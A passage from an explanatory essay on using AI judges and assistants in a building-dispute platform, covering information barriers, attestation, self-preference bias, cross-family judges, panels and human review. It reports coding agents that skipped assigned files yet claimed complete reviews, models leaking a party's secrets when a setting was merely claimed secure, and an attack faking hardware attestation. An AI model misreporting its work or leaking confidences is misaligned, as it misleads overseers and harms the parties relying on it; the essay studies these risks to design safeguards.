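In a broader proposal from the same year, Google researchers Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) argued in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* that a capable model could act as a trusted third party for tasks too loosely defined for cryptography. The model must keep nothing between uses, and the parties must be able to verify what goes in and out. In one example, a landlord and a business tenant agree on a model that views the day's camera recordings and can report only whether there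 is serious damage. The paper described the necessary properties as "only partially achievable" at the time.

Duddu and He (2026) have since built a working version, described in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. They found that protected hardware wasn't enough, because the model could reveal one party's data in its answer to another. So they trained the model to resist leaking data and added a monitor that rewrites answers containing sensitive information.

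These systems use the secret to produce an answer and then erase it so that no one can use it again. That wouldn't protect the builder, because a judge that hears about the crew and rules on the claim has already used the secret against him, even if the judge is erased afterward. The judge would have to forget the secret before ruling, and the easiest way to arrange that is never to give it the secret.

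An erasable system is better used as a mediator. If the builder and the homeowner privately entered their settlement figures of $30,000 and $25,000, a sealed mediator could report only that the figures don't overlap, and then be erased. A fresh judge would know neither figure, so it would hold no confidences of the kind that Hong Kong law requires an arbitrator to disclose. The parties would lose the nudge towards a compromise that a human mediator could give them. The sealed mediator could also be allowed to make proposals, but each one would reveal a little more about the private figures.

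### What the parties would have to verify

No test can show directly that every copy of a secret is gone. The parties would instead need proof that the program had no way to make an outside copy, and that its only working copy vanished when it stopped. This starts with attestation, in which the hardware signs a fingerprint of the program. Duddu and He write it as:

Signature = Sign(Hash(program), random number)

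The hash is the program's fingerprint. Whoever checks the signature supplies a new random number each time, so the operator can't reuse an old one. The builder can then compare the fingerprint with that of a program that an expert he trusts has inspected. The expert has to confirm that the program saves no notes, writes nothing readable to disk and erases its memory at the end. The homeowner needs similar proof of which program ran as the judge and which documents it received. Duddu and He's system includes attestations of operations on the parties' data and queries.

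Shumailov and colleagues point out that, in practice, full inspection requires open models and open code, which rules out most of the strongest commercial models. The hardware can also fail. *TEE.fail* describes attacks on several companies' protected hardware that tapped the connection between a server's processor and its memory. The attackers extracted signing keys, which let them run work outside the protected environment and still pass the attestation check. Such an attack requires physical access to the machine, but the company running the platform, or its cloud provider, has that access.

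The parties also shouldn't leave the checking to their AI agents. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten models act for an inventor and scored how much each revealed, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the models learned that the setting was not secure, and 0.45 when the prompt merely claimed that it was. A passing attestation raised the average only to 0.47, and three models revealed less. A failed attestation cut it to 0.09. The attestations were simulated, but the models still gave an unsupported claim almost as much weight as apparent proof. Ordinary software can reliably check a signature and refuse to send the secret if the check fails.

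### What the judge loses

By design, the barrier makes the judge less informed. In the earlier calculation, the documents left an even chance that the builder had caused the three weeks of delay, and his remark raised it to 80%. A judge that knew of the remark and ruled for the homeowner on that point would be wrong in a fifth of such cases, while a judge with only the documents would be wrong in half of them, whichever way it ruled.

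That comparison assumes the builder would have made the remark anyway. As in mediation, people would say less if their admissions could reach the judge, and the helper would give worse advice because it wouldn't hear the awkward facts. Legal systems protect conversations between lawyers and clients for much the same reason.

Withholding the helper's context from the judge can also remove harmless knowledge. Song found no significant overall difference between a review in a fresh conversation and a single review in the original one. Reviewing in the original conversation caught more of the planted errors about whether the work suited its setting (18%, against 13% in the fresh one) but fewer of the most serious errors (32%, against 40%). Song did not test these two differences for significance, so they may be due to chance.

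Song tried to recover the harmless knowledge by giving fresh reviewers the original request as well as the work. Their F1 score was 23.8%, compared with 28.6% for reviewers that saw only the work. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057), but there is no sign that the request helped. Giving the request to a judge would also be risky. The builder's request to his assistant, for example, included an instruction to leave out the empty weeks.

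### The builder's claim behind the barrier

Suppose the platform adopts all of these measures. The builder drafts his claim in a private chat and files it, and the homeowner files her letter. The software then copies the filed documents into a fresh context with no stored memory, and both parties can inspect the list of copied documents.

| Item | Does the judge receive it? | What could still go wrong |
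|---|---|---|
| The final claim | Yes | It may contain the helper's misreading of the contract |
| The remark about the crew | No | A saved note or a helper's summary could carry it across |
| Earlier drafts | No | The filed document could contain tracked changes |
| The helper's table of delays | Only if the builder files it | The judge could treat it as established fact |
| The site diary | Yes, in full | The judge could skip part of it |

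*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites evidence of the last risk from a study in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. The platform could require the judge to cite a diary entry for each of the nine weeks, and have ordinary software check that the entries exist.

Under that requirement, the judge would also see the three weeks with little or nothing in the diary and could ask both parties who was working on the site then. The question comes from a gap in the record, so asking it doesn't betray the builder's confidence. He could admit that the crew was elsewhere, or explain that they had left because the windows hadn't arrived, and the homeowner could respond. If he asked his helper to write that the crew had been there, the helper would know this was false and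 should refuse.

The builder could still win money for a delay he caused if he lies without the helper or if the judge accepts vague entries in the diary. The homeowner would face the same risk before a human judge who had never heard the builder's private remarks. The barrier also cannot stop the judge from misreading the notice clause in the same way the helper did.

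## Giving the judging to a different model, a test or a person

Even behind an information barrier, the judge shares the helper's writing preferences and blind spots. To address these, the platform has to use a different judge, or at least change how the judge reads and scores the claim.

### Why auditors can't check their own firm's work

Accountants have rules for a similar problem. An auditor examines a company's accounts so that investors can rely on them. If the auditor's firm also kept the books, the firm would be examining its own work. In the international ethics code for accountants, IESBA (2025) calls this a self-review threat, meaning the threat that an accountant won't properly evaluate an earlier judgment or activity that the current work relies on.

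The definition covers earlier work by anyone in the same firm, so assigning a colleague who has never seen the books doesn't remove the threat. A fresh copy of the assistant is in much the same position as that colleague.

With ordinary clients, a firm can sometimes manage the self-review threat, for example by having someone outside the audit team provide the service. But ICAEW's *Provision of non-assurance services to an audit client* (2025) explains that a firm may not sell listed companies, banks or insurers a service that might create this threat to the audit, because no safeguard is good enough. The rules also apply when a firm sells or licenses technology that performs the service.

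US law lists the forbidden services. Under U.S. Congress' *Public Law 107-204* (2002), known as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a firm that audits a listed company may not also sell it:

- bookkeeping
- design of financial information systems
- valuations and fairness opinions
- actuarial services
- outsourced internal audit
- management or human-resources functions
- broking, investment advice or investment banking
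- legal services, or expert services unrelated to the audit

The auditors' oversight board can add to the list. Other services, including tax work, need advance approval from the company's audit committee.

These bans apply whether or not anyone has shown that a particular auditor was biased. A platform that followed the same principle would draft claims or judge them, but not both. However, changing firms is enough for auditors only because a new firm brings new people, whereas another dispute platform might run the same model.

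### Disguising who wrote the text

An easier option is to keep the judge and make its own work harder to recognise. Hiding the author's name made very little difference in Ansari and colleagues' medical study, so the text itself has to change. Mahbub and Feng tried this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), using five models and 2,086 reading-comprehension questions. Each model chose an answer and explained it, then judged pairs in which only one answer was right. DeepSeek-V3 picked its own answer in 73% of its comparisons, although that answer was right in only 66%.

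A separate model then replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. The judges recognised their own work less often, and when their own answer was wrong, they picked the correct answer more often. The same edits had much less effect on judges comparing two other models' answers, and human raters found the original and edited versions equal in quality. The improvement therefore seems to come mostly from hiding which answer was the judge's own.

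A fuller disguise made the judges favour their own wrong answers more, though Mahbub and Feng had expected it to work even better. They had each judge paraphrase the rival answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. With no difference in style to go on, the judges apparently chose the answer they agreed with.

They also swapped the explanations, pairing the judge's chosen option with its rival's reasoning and the rival's option with the judge's reasoning. The three stronger models became more willing to pick the rival's correct option when it came with reasoning they had written, while the weaker models became less willing. Style can therefore sometimes outweigh a strong judge's own belief about the answer.

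Having the assistant rewrite the homeowner's letter in its own style could therefore backfire. Changing a few words in the builder's claim looks more promising, but the platform would have to leave quotations unchanged. Words that can be synonyms in an essay, such as "promptly" and "immediately", may mean different things in a notice clause.

### Splitting the verdict into smaller choices

Yang and colleagues tested a remedy that changes only the judge's instructions, in the same April 2026 study where they measured bias on near-ties. They used 100 everyday requests and answers from 20 models, and counted a preference only if the judge picked the same answer when the two were shown in either order.

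LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, had the largest bias towards its own answers. It picked them in 74.1% of near-ties, compared with a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest bias in the other direction. It picked its own answers in 19.3% of near-ties, compared with a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −22.9 points. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' answers, and three had a bias close to zero.

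A judge that can't tell good answers from bad may look unbiased, so Yang and colleagues also gave each model 100 pairs of answers with a large difference in quality. Thirteen models picked the better answer at least 80% of the time. Of these, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four favoured others by more than 8, and three were within 8 points either way.

This suggests a platform could look for a capable judge with little bias, but would have to test that judge on the kind of work the platform handles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged its own answers harshly here, yet Pombal and colleagues found it lenient towards its own code.

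Yang and colleagues tested a remedy on four models with a high bias. The judge chose a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that won at least three became the overall winner. They report that this reduced the bias by 31.5% on average, and that the judges remained about as good at spotting clearly better answers. Asking the judges to reason before deciding sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

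LongCat's bias fell by 69.9%, which accounts for much of the 31.5% average reduction. The other three models must have averaged a reduction of only about 10% to 19%, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall average. The paper also describes the original method in two ways, once as a choice between two answers and once as separate scores for each, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from splitting up the verdict.

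The near-ties are also uncertain, because the automatic method agreed with human experts on whether two answers were equally good in 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases. Yang and colleagues add that they could not fully separate a model's preference for itself from a preference for its model family.

A majority of five criteria would be a poor way to decide the building dispute, because the builder's claim could win on relevance, depth, logic and clarity even if the homeowner's letter was right about the facts.

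### A judge from another family

A model from another developer is less likely to share the helper's style and mistakes. Lu and colleagues measured the benefit with a quantity they call verifier gain:

Verifier gain = (share of accepted answers that are right) − (share of all answers that are right)

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right. When it checks its own work, it accepts 55 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones, so about 65% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 5 percentage points. An outside judge accepts 50 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones, so about 77% of its accepted answers are right, a gain of 17 points.

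In the real experiments, gains were largest on average when the judge came from a different model family, smaller when it came from the same family, and smallest when a model checked itself. Models that solved more problems did not gain more from checking themselves, which may be because some of them had already done most of the useful checking while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and the older Qwen2.5.

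A judge from a different model family would probably help the homeowner, provided it is about as capable as the helper. It would still make some of the same mistakes as the helper, since models from different companies often give the same wrong answer.

### What a panel adds

The platform could also ask three models and follow the majority. Suppose each is wrong in 20% of cases. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is:

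3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, or 10.4%

If the three always err together, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, and the extra judges add nothing. Real panels fall somewhere in between. One simple model has the judges share a single verdict in a fraction c of cases and decide independently in the rest. The correlation between their errors is then c, and the majority's error rate is:

0.104 + 0.096 × c

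*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.56 between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers where the better one was known. In the simple model, that correlation would give a panel of the three an error rate of about 15.8%, so the panel would achieve less than half the improvement that independent judges would.

Hossain and colleagues also convert the correlation into an effective number of judges:

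Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

For three judges with a correlation of 0.56, this is 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4. The judges were right 92% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. On 300 pairs about safety, the majority vote was right 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the average judge.

Using judges from different companies didn't help much. On the first set, the strongest models' errors had an average correlation of 0.42 across companies, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key, because judges who correctly disagree with a wrong key appear to share an error. Hossain and colleagues report that adding random mistakes to the key barely changed the correlation, but they tested this on a panel of weaker judges, which were often wrong anyway.

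Strong and weak judges shared far fewer errors, with a correlation of about 0.07. Adding five weaker models to six strong ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5% on the first set and from 67.3% to 71.3% on the safety pairs. On the first set, though, the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok did better than all eleven models.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar limit with nine models from seven families. The models judged how two short texts were related, for example whether one followed from the other, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 51 questions. When they all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

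The best single judge scored 71.8% on that set, against 72.0% for the panel, and beat the panel on two other sets by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But a platform wouldn't know in advance which judge would be best, so a panel can still protect it from a bad choice. In the building dispute, a panel could also outvote the helper's model if that model was the only one that favored the claim for its style. Leaving the helper's model family off the panel would be simpler.

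### Correcting the scores

If a platform knows how much a judge overrates its own model's work, it can subtract that amount from the judge's scores. This works well when the judge overrates everything by the same amount. But suppose a judge overrates one claim in ten by 2 points because it shares the helper's mistake, and scores the other nine correctly. Subtracting the average error of 0.2 points makes those nine scores 0.2 points too low and leaves the tenth 1.8 points too high.

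Weighting the votes on a panel has a similar weakness. Kohli tried established methods that give more weight to better judges. Even with access to the right answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and one with independent errors. When all nine judges are wrong, no set of weights can produce the right answer.

A correction also needs trusted examples. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number of human-checked answers needed by more than half. An evaluation that needs 1,000 such answers without an AI judge would still need at least 500 with one.

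### Training the bias out

Developers can also change the judge itself. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Breaking the Mirror* with one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. Three models from other families judged the same pairs to establish which summary was better. Reminding Llama about the bias corrected none of its biased votes, and fine-tuning corrected 49%.

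Steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it judges, corrected up to 97% of the votes in which Llama had wrongly preferred its own summary. But it also overturned between 47% and 93% of the votes in which Llama had rightly preferred its own, depending on the version of steering. Fine-tuning overturned only 11% of those correct votes.

Suppose the judge votes for its own summary 100 times, rightly in 60 cases and wrongly in 40. One version of steering corrects 97% of the wrong votes but also overturns 87% of the right ones, so the number of correct votes falls from 60 to about 47. Fine-tuning would raise it from 60 to about 73. A judge that almost always votes against its own work is no fairer than one with the opposite bias, and the builder would have good reason to object to it.

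### Writers and reviewers in coding tools

Software teams already divide writing and reviewing between AI agents. In Anthropic's *Best practices*, a developer states what they want and Claude Code, the company's coding tool, plans and writes it. The guide also says the model performs worse as its context fills up. After a long job, a reviewer that starts with a fresh context may therefore do better, even if the writer has no bias towards its own work.

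Course slides from UT Austin give an example in which a user asks an agent to stop stored data leaking from one customer to another. The agent edits the code, adds a test, runs all the tests and reports that the fix is correct. But if it has misunderstood the leak, its new test may check for the wrong thing. The slides recommend having Claude review work by Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and vice versa. They also recommend letting the reviewer read the code but not change it. This restriction is useful because a reviewer that rewrites the code soon has to judge its own work.

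A related set of UT Austin slides recommends giving a fresh reviewer only the changed lines of code, without the writer's explanation of them, and asking for specific problems.

This is sensible teaching advice, but the slides don't measure how many more faults the arrangement catches. Khullar and colleagues found that models judged their own patches more accurately in a new conversation, while Song found no clear improvement when a fresh copy of the same model looked for planted errors. Using another company's model should help more.

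### Tests that don't depend on a model's opinion

When a program can settle the question, the result doesn't depend on the judge's taste. In Pombal and colleagues' study, running the tests would have caught every failure that GPT-5 missed in its own code.

If the helper misread the contract, a test it wrote will repeat the misreading and pass the claim. The platform should take tests from someone other than the helper, or at least have an unrelated model or a person check the helper's tests.

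In the building dispute, software can count the days between the start of a delay and the builder's email about it. But someone still has to decide whether the notice period ran from the day the windows were late or the day the crew had to stop, and that choice may change the count.

### A person who decides

A human arbitrator doesn't share the model's weights and can ask questions that nobody wrote into a test. But a person who only reviews an AI's draft is susceptible to automation bias. IESBA's code warns accountants about this bias and about anchoring, where people don't properly weigh later information against what they saw first.

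To limit anchoring, the arbitrator could read the documents and write a provisional answer before opening the draft. This takes more time, which reduces the savings that made AI attractive for a $48,000 dispute. The platform could also include a few unannounced drafts with known errors in the arbitrator's training and count how many the arbitrator catches. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of anchoring, because the drafts may be good.

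A person doing the judging also needs the information barrier. The judges whom Wistrich and colleagues tested often failed to ignore what they shouldn't have known, so an arbitrator who had read the builder's chat would be a poor replacement for an AI judge that hadn't.

### When the outside judge is worse

Using an independent judge helps little if that judge is inaccurate. In Hossain and colleagues' first test, five small open models averaged 66% accuracy, compared with 92% for GPT, Claude and Grok. Choosing one of the small models to judge a dispute just because the model comes from another family would probably add more errors than it removed.

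The choice also depends on how often the helper's work is wrong. Suppose the helper's model, acting as judge, rules correctly in 98% of cases where the claim should succeed but only 30% of cases where it should fail, while a weaker outside judge rules correctly in 85% of both kinds of case.

| Claims that should fail | Correct rulings by the helper's model | Correct rulings by the outside judge |
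|---|---|---|
| 10 in 100 | 91 | 85 |
| 40 in 100 | 71 | 85 |

The outside judge is more accurate overall once more than about 19% of claims should fail. Disputes probably exceed that share more often than ordinary drafting work does, because people tend to contest claims that look weak. Overall accuracy also doesn't show who bears the errors. Even in the first row, a homeowner who deserved to win would lose 70% of the time with the helper's model as judge and 15% of the time with the outside judge.

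Mahbub and Feng found a similar reversal in real models. DeepSeek-V3 judged more accurately than Llama 4 Scout overall, but less accurately than Scout when DeepSeek-V3's own answer was wrong.

Sometimes a model can check its own work well enough. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a small Qwen model answered questions and then judged its own answers. Among the half of its answers that it rated most reliable, 12% were wrong on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and 35% were wrong on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. A platform might reasonably let the same model check the arithmetic in a claim, but not judge a disputed reading of the contract.

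### The designs compared

The table shows how each design, used alone, affects the three channels of distortion. Self-preference has two columns, one for style and one for shared mistakes, because a design can fix the first without fixing the second. Except where noted, the judge can still read the builder's private chat. Several entries are inferences from how the design works, since nobody has tested every combination.

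| Design | Taste for its own kind of text | Mistakes shared with the helper | Commitment to an earlier act | Private knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, fresh context, no stored memory | Leaves | Leaves | Removes | Removes |
| A few words changed to disguise the author | Reduces | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
| Separate choices on five criteria | Reduces | Probably leaves | Unknown | Leaves |
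| Judge from another family | Mostly removes | Reduces | Reduces | Leaves |
| Panel from several families | Reduces | Reduces somewhat | Reduces | Leaves |
| Statistical correction | Reduces | Mostly leaves | Unknown | Leaves |
| Fine-tuning or steering | Reduces, with new errors | Unknown | Unknown | Leaves |
| Objective test that the helper didn't write, where one exists | Removes | Removes, if the test is sound | Removes | Removes |
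| Person who decides from the record alone | Mostly removes | Reduces | Removes | Removes |
| Person who approves an AI draft | Reduces, if the person checks carefully | Reduces, if the person checks carefully | Reduces, if the person checks carefully | Leaves, if the AI saw the chat |
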